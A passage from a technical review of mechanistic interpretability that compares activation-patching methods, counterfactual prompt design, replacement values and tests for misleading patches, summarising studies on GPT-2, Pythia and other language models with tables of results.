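With EAP-IG scoring, the difference for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers was 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with means, so these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. For circuits made of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 36.1 points. Relevance patching, a second scoring method, gave 5.4 and 6.9 points for the larger components and 26.8 and 30.7 for neurons. The difference was therefore much larger for neuron circuits under both replacements and both scoring methods.

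The circuits were much less consistent. For the same task, the two scoring methods produced component circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of scoring method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, but the broad conclusion still held.

This supports the view that the drawn circuit is less stable than the facts about the model, but it also makes transfer weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. If removing one task's circuit damages an unrelated task just as much, many of its components must do something both tasks need. A circuit might then work in a second condition because it contains these general-purpose components. In the Pythia study, the connections found in only one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the prompt or spread their attention widely.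 These heads seem more likely to provide general support than to do the copying.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used matched pairs and a fast approximation to patching to pick the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. They then gave those neurons their counterfactual values while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 if they didn't.

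Han and colleagues repeated this with means and zeros in one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the neurons | Counterfactual prompt: same / other | Mean: same / other | Zero: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
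| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The same-domain drop is larger in all twelve comparisons, so the claim that these neurons are specialised by domain doesn't depend on the choice of replacement, though the size of the drop does. Replacing the physical-reasoning neurons causes a drop of 14.9 points with counterfactual values and 1.8 with means. Replacing the language neurons causes a drop 49 times as large within their domain as outside it with counterfactual values, but only 10 to 12 times as large with the other two replacements. One would expect larger drops from a replacement that pushes the model towards the wrong answer, as the name swap did in the toy model.

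All three studies chose their connections or neurons by comparing original and counterfactual prompts, then changed the replacement only when testing those choices. The results show that components found with one replacement still matter under another, though not equally. The results can't show that a search with zeros or means would have found the same components, and for the compiled model X-Proportion it would not have.

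### Evidence that more than the drawing varies

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues found that causal scores measured on a single input vary widely from one input to the next, even before any search for a circuit begins, and that discovery methods amplify this variation.

A cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a difference between circuits. Suppose a search keeps every connection that scores above 0.10. A connection that scores 0.11 on one set of prompts and 0.09 on another appears only in the first circuit, although its effect has hardly changed. ACDC can amplify small differences further because each removal affects every later measurement. In the Pythia study, most connections found under only one condition were borderline. When the researchers ranked connections by EAP-IG scores, 59% to 84% of the single-condition connections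 would have scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

That part of the result fits phantom specialisation well. The variation in single-input scores is harder to explain this way, because those scores are measured before any circuit is chosen. A head that matters a lot on one prompt and little on the next may be doing different things on each. Bayat Makou and colleagues themselves cite a study by Franco and colleagues (2026) that traced the IOI task prompt by prompt and found distinct families of circuits for different templates. A head that copies the name in all of them could carry different internal signals in different templates, so part of the computation would change even though the components stayed the same.

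The word "mechanism" is also a problem, because the evidence may not be enough to single out one explanation of a network. This is called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and exhaustively enumerated the possible explanations of each network. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that all matched the same network's internal states.

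The first of these findings supports Bayat Makou and colleagues, since it shows that different circuits can do the same job. The other two count against the "one mechanism" in their title. If several algorithms can pass the same tests, finding two interchangeable circuits doesn't establish that the model has only one way of doing the task. The model could have two parallel routes that give the same answers, and each search could happen to keep a different one. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out, so their results are closer to showing that many circuits produce the same input–output behaviour.

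Circuits that do well on average can still fail on individual prompts, and circuits that fail on different prompts are not fully interchangeable. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both failed on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. The Pythia circuits show a milder version of this. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, depending on the pair. Pairs from different word-frequency bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, so word frequency doesn't explain the disagreement.

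### Running each circuit under the other's conditions

The most direct way to test whether a difference between two circuits matters is to run each circuit under the conditions that produced the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for Pythia-160m with two versions of the copying task, with and without the ten filler words.

| Circuit found on | Tested without filler | Tested with filler |
|---|---|---|
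| Prompts without filler | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with filler | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The two circuits seem to share a mechanism, although their overlap is only 0.54 and a comparison of their diagrams might suggest two. The circuit found with filler does better on both kinds of prompt, including prompts without filler. The circuit found without filler therefore looks like a less complete version of the same mechanism rather than one specialized for prompts without filler.

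The same design would work for replacement values. A researcher could search for one circuit using means and another using counterfactual prompts, then score both circuits under both replacements. Repeating each search would show how much circuits differ even when the replacement stays the same. Pomerants and colleagues came close to this in their protein model, but all four of their counterfactuals removed the same information. Zhang and colleagues compared four IOI circuits, but these came from different search methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the replacement.

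A one-sided result would be informative too. The X-Proportion circuit found with zeros should work under both replacements, while the one found with counterfactual strings should fail under zeroing because it lacks the direct connection that carries the positions. That failure would show how the two circuits differ, but it would give no reason to think the model has two mechanisms. There would be much stronger evidence for two mechanisms if each circuit worked only under its own conditions, as in the models trained on two rules.

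## What a matched pair isolates and what it misses

The two prompts in a matched pair should differ only in the variable under study, but changing a single word usually changes several things. Patching picks up components that process any of these differences, including differences the researcher didn't mean to test. It misses components that process only what the prompts share. For example, the IOI name swap misses the components that determine that a name comes next. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian translation as the counterfactual to find where the model tracks the language, and "The Louvre is in" to find where it processes the landmark.

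Unintended differences are harder to spot. For a task on Boolean logic, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes counterfactuals by changing one element of an expression, such as "or" to "and", to flip the expression's truth value. The operator and the truth value change together, so a component that carries only the operator can score as highly as one that carries the truth value. The harmful and harmless requests that researchers pair to study refusal can also differ in topic and wording.

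### Five ways to change the names

In the IOI prompt "John and Mary … John", the correct name is "Mary", which comes second in the opening clause. The table shows how different counterfactuals affect three properties of the prompt. All the counterfactuals except the third come from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Names in the counterfactual | Correct name | Its place in the opening | Does a name repeat? |
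|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | First | Yes |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Second | Yes |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | First | Yes |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | None | No |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | None | No |

Swapping only the second subject, the usual choice, changes both the correct name and its position. A component that carries "John" and one that carries "copy the first name" can therefore both show an effect. Also reversing the two opening names keeps the correct name in second position, so only the name differs.

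Changing only the order of the names leaves "Mary" as the answer to both prompts, so the denominator of the usual patching score is close to zero. A patch could still change the output. If a component makes later heads copy the first name, putting its value from the counterfactual run into the original run should push the model towards "John", which is wrong on both prompts. A researcher would have to look at the raw logits to see this effect.

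Redrawing all the names removes the repetition and leaves no correct answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared this contrast with a name swap in GPT-2 small. When they noised heads using redrawn names, head 5.5, an induction head, ranked second of 144. With swapped names, all four of the circuit's induction heads fell outside the top 26. This makes sense, since a name repeats in both prompts of a swapped pair. (Zhang and Nanda did detect one induction head with a swap, so these heads aren't always invisible to it.)

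The swap has an apparent advantage, which is that noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically. The rank correlation was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with redrawn ones, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15 with redrawn names. But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also shows why close pairs agree so well:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If the two prompts put the rest of the model in nearly the same state, the effect has little to depend on. Noising and denoising may therefore agree only because the two prompts differ very little.

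### Recalling facts or copying them

An unnoticed property of the prompts can change the explanation of a result, as a dispute about factual recall shows. Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. One typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Apple" or "Google". In GPT-2 small, two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, favoured the factual answer by lowering the score of the false one. Multiplying their attention to the false answer raised the share of factual completions from 4% to about 50%.

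Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-ran these experiments in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and noticed that the subject contained the correct answer in 62.3% of the 10,000 CounterFact sentences for GPT-2. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007", where a model only has to copy a word from the subject to name the maker.

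Campregher and colleagues separated the sentences whose subject contains the correct answer from the rest and multiplied the heads' attention by ten. GPT-2 then gave the correct answer for 71% of these sentences and 23% of the rest. In the second group, 45% of completions were neither the correct answer nor the false one. Ortu and colleagues had strengthened the heads' attention only to the false answer, so the intervention probably suppressed that word and let the model copy the correct one from the subject. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where 29% of the sentences had the answer in their subject, so the larger model seems to rely more on recall.

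They then made the statement in the prompt true and strengthened the heads' attention. The share of correct completions in GPT-2 fell below 90% when the attention was five times as strong and below 70% at ten times. Heads that suppress only false statements should not have caused this drop, so these heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true.

Dotsinski and colleagues also turned the prompt's second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". Without any intervention, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer about 50% of the time, compared with 5% for the original format, although the two sets of prompts weren't identical. Much of the model's tendency to give the false answer had come from repeating the sentence word for word.

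Both teams reproduced the main results, so the heads do affect which answer the model gives, but the explanation of what they do has changed. The experiments rescaled attention instead of patching activations, but a matched pair would have the same problem, because replacing "Honda Aviator" with "Microsoft Office 2007" changes both the fact to recall and a word the model could copy.

### Making rival explanations predict different answers

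To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect pie with Ann. Earlier studies concluded that models do this by position, registering that pie is in the second clause and retrieving the name from there. The best evidence came from prompts with only two or three clauses. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses prompts on which this explanation and two others predict different answers.

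The original prompt says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual says "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of the counterfactual into the original run, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The output should then depend on what the copied state contains:

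- Positional: if it contains "the second clause", the model should answer "jam".
- Lexical: if it contains "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original.
- Reflexive: if it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

If it contains none of these, the answer should stay "tea". A simpler pair would have kept the original clauses and changed only the question, to one about what Ann loves. All three explanations would then have predicted "ale".

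In lists of 20 clauses, position explained almost all of a small Gemma model's answers near the start and end of the list, but only about 20% of its answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms explained part of the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The copied state might have contained the finished answer instead of a pointer to it, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question. The researchers therefore made a new counterfactual in which Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't appear in the original prompt. Patching at the layer they had been testing didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The model can therefore give an answer that is missing from the prompt, so the earlier state seems to have held a pointer whose target wasn't in the original prompt.

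The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the patched model's output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the old explanation, which uses position alone, and 0.50 for treating all the clauses as equally likely. Much of the old explanation's failure comes from assuming that the model picks out exactly one clause. When the positional signal can spread to neighbouring clauses, position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word in the clause the question asks for. Combining all three mechanisms still gives a better fit.

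The shared task that Arad and colleagues describe includes a separate track for this kind of test. A proposed variable passes if changing it in a causal model has the same effect as patching the component that is supposed to carry it.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even a careful edit changes the wording of a prompt as well as its meaning, and models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, so the effect of the gender swap may largely reflect sensitivity to wording rather than gender bias.

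Yang and colleagues propose comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. The shares have to match because larger rewrites change more answers. On one question, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

They applied this baseline to MedPerturb, a dataset from an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They tested four kinds of edit on 100 cases, using three questions about treatment, two Llama models and five measures of change. These combinations gave 120 tests, and only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase. All 5 were on the smaller model, with edits that added expressive language, and none involved gender.

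Comparing the effects with the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt would have been too lenient. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than that variation, but 12 of those 14 didn't exceed the paraphrase baseline.

The method can detect strong effects. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. With only 100 cases, though, the method could miss weak effects. Also, a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too high.

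Most of the five measures in the comparison also ignore the direction of the change. Suppose a gender swap always makes a model recommend less treatment, while paraphrases push it either way at random. Both could change the same number of answers, but only the swap would reveal a bias.

Yang and colleagues therefore estimated the direction of the effect separately, on a task where Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing it to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by a small amount, about 0.5.

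Paraphrase baselines have been used to test whole prompts, and patching could use them to test components. A researcher would patch a component with its value on a paraphrase of the original prompt, then with its value on the counterfactual, and compare the effects. If the paraphrase has just as large an effect in the same direction, the experiment gives little reason to think the component carries the intended variable.

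### Several causes can hide one another

Activation patching with a pair that isolates the right variable can still miss components that use it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two reasons, both familiar from philosophical work on causation.

Several causes may each be enough to produce the same effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one throw is removed, so removing one throw at a time suggests that neither mattered.

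This is the OR case from the toy circuits. In a milder form, a neuron's activation is 0.95 when one of two earlier neurons is active and 1.0 when both are, so removing one lowers it by only 0.05.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found large effects of this general kind in the IOI circuit. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, in a prompt with redrawn names raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Replacing the same head in the original run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. Replacing head 10.2, a backup, lowers it by 0.05 on its own but by 0.31 once the main name movers are gone. Replacing all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the circuit lowers it by 4.75, so effects measured one head at a time are a poor guide to joint effects.

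Mueller distinguishes backups from causes that are fully active at the same time and are each sufficient to produce the effect. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated such causes in a large language model. Mueller notes that the effects of several components usually add up. When they do, each component has a measurable effect of its own.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) patched groups of 12 neurons to try to change models' answers to questions. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and the answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from a simpler question about who the main character is, the answer changed to Simba. Across three small models and up to 11 questions per model, patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of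 each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Unlike in Mueller's case, the neurons weren't masking one another's effects, since adding up their individual effects predicted the subsets' effects fairly well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90). Separate subsets could each change the answer mainly when the model was less sure of it to begin with, so a smaller push was enough. Yavuz also chose the neurons partly for their individual effects, which would tend to exclude hidden causes.

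### Effects do not always pass along a chain

The other problem is that A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A making any difference to C. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker and makes the hiker duck. Ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

A component can strongly affect a later component that matters for the answer while also affecting other parts of the model that cancel that effect. Patching it then barely changes the output, so a search that scores components by their effect on the output will leave it out.

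Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had mapped this behaviour as a circuit of features, which are directions in activation space that a separate network learns to identify. Their circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number in a sequence, but nothing that feeds into it.

Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output. The search found a chain in which early features detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and even later ones detect increasing sequences. It also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than counting. Keeping every such local connection would soon make the circuit too large to interpret.

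### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for a pair that varies too little, or varies the wrong thing, is to use several contrasts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with close pairs to explore what each component does, then using a wide range of prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis. Each new contrast needs another set of runs and produces another ranking to explain. A new contrast also helps only if someone has thought of the right alternative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, could build prompts that separated three mechanisms because they already had those mechanisms in mind.

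Like Chen and colleagues, Mueller recommends patching in both directions. Testing components together is more thorough but quickly becomes impractical, because GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by removing a known group of important components and then looking for others whose effects have grown. On the IOI task, this recovered the backups Wang and colleagues had documented. But a researcher has to find the main group first, and the method looks only for its backups.

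*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a known group of heads. It patches sets of heads together, sometimes holding later heads at their original values so they can't compensate, and trains a program to find the sets with the largest effects. In the IOI circuit, ordinary noising gave the backup heads a larger effect than the main name movers (0.74 against 0.14). Averaging over sets, with later heads held fixed, gave the main name movers the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60).

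The overall gains were much smaller. Across 15 combinations of model and task, removing the circuits found by the default version of the trained method scored 0.65 for damage, compared with 0.64 for circuits found by noising one head at a time. Both methods scored 0.59 on faithfulness. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, training took at most 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head, but on the two smaller models training was two to eight times slower than noising. Holding all eligible later heads fixed made the circuits worse on every measure in GPT-2 and Llama. So accounting for hidden causes can reverse the ranking of particular heads without improving the average circuit much.

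Control pairs take less work and address a different problem, since almost any activation from another input may disrupt the answer. Yavuz patched the same groups of 12 neurons with their values from an unrelated two-step question. This typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the correct answer, although the figure varied widely between questions. Values from the matching question shifted the preference by 152% to 189%, enough to reverse it. Perhaps half of the effect was therefore not specific to Simba.

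In another experiment, on capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons in a smaller model cut its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions also did almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so they probably worked like component A in the toy model and carried no information about a particular country, which the random-neuron control alone would not have shown.

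## Does the replacement push the model into states it never reaches?

Yavuz's controls showed that patching in activations from an unrelated question can remove most of a model's preference for the right answer. This effect may reflect what the patched neurons normally do, or it may only mean that the model performs poorly when given a combination of activations it has never produced before.

Even a replacement value that the model produces on a real prompt can create an unnatural combination of activations. Suppose a researcher takes one head's output from the IOI prompt that repeats "Mary" and puts it into the run that repeats "John". The other heads still carry information about the second prompt, and no single prompt would make the model produce both.

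In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found signs of this mismatch in GPT-2 small when they took replacement values from prompts with three new names. With the 26 heads of the IOI circuit running normally, replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit's heads already replaced, replacing the other 118 raised it by 1.08. These 118 heads therefore help the model when the circuit runs normally, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit has values from another prompt. Some of the damage from replacing a circuit thus comes from mixing the two prompts.

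They also derive a limit on the interaction between a component and the rest of the model:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the rest) × (maximum curvature)

The two changes are the distances the activations move when the researcher switches prompts. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. A closely matched pair of prompts keeps both changes small. When the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the results of noising and denoising had a rank correlation of 0.996, even higher than for swapped names.

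The parts of an AND circuit interact in ordinary use, so an interaction doesn't prove that a state is unnatural. But compiled models are a poor place to look for unnatural states, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a circle to show that the same mismatch can arise inside a single component. Suppose the activations of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's value from the second prompt gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

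For some pairs of prompts, patching only one of two neurons will produce a combination of values that the model never reaches, unless every value of one neuron can occur with every value of the other. Neurons that vary together don't meet this condition. Patching a component's whole activation avoids the problem within that component, but the patched activation may still be one that never occurs with the rest of the run's activations.

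Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested three kinds of intervention:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations.
- Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with a reconstruction built from a small number of learned features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space to swap so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

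All three produced activations that were further from natural activations than a comparable natural sample was. None is an ordinary swap of a whole component between matched prompts. Grant and colleagues also stress that divergence alone doesn't make a result wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, changing their values from (2, 3) to (7, −2) has no effect on the output, even if no prompt ever produces the second pair. The same is true if the next layer uses only the sign of a value. Suppose two neurons take the values (10, 8) on one prompt and (2, 1) on another. Patching the second neuron's value from the second prompt into the first prompt gives (10, 1), a new combination, but a layer that uses only the sign of that value gives the same output.

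For pernicious divergence, Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ determine y. The original activations are (1, 1, 1, 1), which give y = 1. The counterfactual activations are (3, 3, −1, −1), which give y = −1. Patching only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1. Although the inserted value came from a real input, the output flips just as it would if h₂ carried the answer.

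Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but their example of mean-difference patching doesn't depend on it. A small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and adding the average difference between the classes' activations makes it classify both B inputs as A. For one input, this works through a unit that natural A inputs also use, but for the other, the whole effect comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. A researcher looking only at the outputs would count both as successes for the same mechanism.

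Whether such states matter depends on what the patch is meant to show. The patch to h₂ is good evidence that h₂ *can* control the output, but bad evidence that the network normally uses h₂ to compute the output. A divergence that looks harmless on the test prompts can also change the answer in a context nobody tested.

Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to keep the patched activations in DAS closer to natural ones. If a patched activation should represent particular values, such as "plural" and "past tense", the method averages natural activations that have those values and penalises the patched activation's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred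 better to unfamiliar classes.

The penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The penalty also requires natural examples with known values, and it works only for interventions that involve training, so it can't help in choosing between zeros and means as replacement values.

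### The subspace illusion

DAS can go wrong in a more specific way. It often patches just one direction of an activation:

patched activation = a + (p′ − p)v

Here a is the original activation, v is a unit vector, and p and p′ are the positions of the original and counterfactual activations along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching can change the output by combining two directions that would each have no effect if patched alone. Activations along a *disconnected* direction differ between the prompts, but no later computation uses them. Changing the activations along a *dormant* direction could change the output, but they are the same on both prompts.

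The disconnected direction can be drawn as east and the dormant one as north. The two prompts' activations differ only from west to east, so patching along the north axis changes nothing. Patching along the north-east diagonal transfers the part of the eastward difference that lies along that diagonal, which moves the activation north as well as east, to a point that neither prompt produces.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is 0 for every input. Suppose the original input is 1 and the counterfactual is 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would give the same output, although the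 network doesn't use the second value on natural inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two opening names the model should copy, then patched between prompts that had the opening names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

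| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. The residual stream shows neither problem. (There, "disconnected" means only that the three name movers don't use that part.)

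An MLP layer has many disconnected directions that such a search can use. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions in the layer are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

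This may also explain why ROME can edit facts at layers where tracing doesn't find them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the interventions had almost no effect.

### Is it an illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction fail. In the toy network, the third value carries the signal, but its direction also has a disconnected part, because a change in the second value can offset a change in the third. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, only 20% of the effect remains, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

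The 20% figure applies only if the shortened direction stays at its new length. The same calculation gives 40% for the *illusory* direction, and rescaling both directions to length 1 restores the full effect for both. The test therefore can't pick out the genuine direction in this network, with or without rescaling, probably because the network has only one output and so only one connected direction.

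Wu and colleagues' broader point is harder to dismiss. Nothing keeps natural activations from varying along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may well have a large disconnected part. They would describe the supposed illusions as facts about distributed representations.

They also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can shrink by half without changing an answer, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction might encode only that pair's answer.

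The criticism of the factual-recall experiment seems right. The 4.2% figure is less damaging, because when several components carry a signal, changing one may not be enough to change the answer. None of these objections explains why patching the whole MLP layer had no such effect. The layer includes the learned direction, so if the model normally used that direction, patching the layer should also have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

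The best remaining defence is that the layer contains two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely to be common, especially since they found such directions in random weights. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking what any learned direction does in the rest of the model.

### Can distance reveal the wrong mechanism?

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gets around this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit switches on only above a threshold that none of the test prompts reaches, so planting the units doesn't change the model's answers to those prompts. If a patch produces the expected answer but disabling the planted units changes the answer back, the patch succeeded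 through the wrong mechanism.

The experiments tested more than 1.4 million interventions on subject–verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". They also compared ways of detecting, without access to the planted labels, which interventions succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen use Hidden-Pathway Contribution to test for unusual activity in later layers, whereas the obvious approach is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. They rerun the patched model but keep each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If most of the preference for that answer disappears, the answer depended on activity outside those ranges.

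The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover all four models. "Visible" pathways push single neurons outside their natural ranges, while "in-range" pathways make only their combination unusual. The last column gives results after moving the later activations closer to nearby natural ones.

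| Task and pathway | Distance at the patch | Later-layer test | Later-layer test with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, visible | 0.21–0.43 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, in-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, visible | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Agreement, in-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance did worse than guessing for every model and pathway, because wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the activations can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger shift. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how natural activations vary together, did better in some cases, but its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

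The later-layer test's high scores on visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because Liu and Chen planted exactly the kind of activity it checks for. They call these cases a sanity check. The in-range pathways are harder to detect, and no detector finds them reliably.

These results are evidence against some current safeguards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patch as pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2 and its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference's effect. But a genuine result should also have a large effect, so this rule could flag many good patches. It could also miss bad patches that stay close to natural activations.

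*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses distance more carefully, by comparing two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3. Steering, patching and adding noise moved activations by similar amounts at both positions, but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that the size of the shift alone didn't cause the effect. It's weaker evidence that the effective interventions worked through the model's normal mechanism, since a hidden pathway could also depend on one position and not the other.

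### Training a patch to succeed

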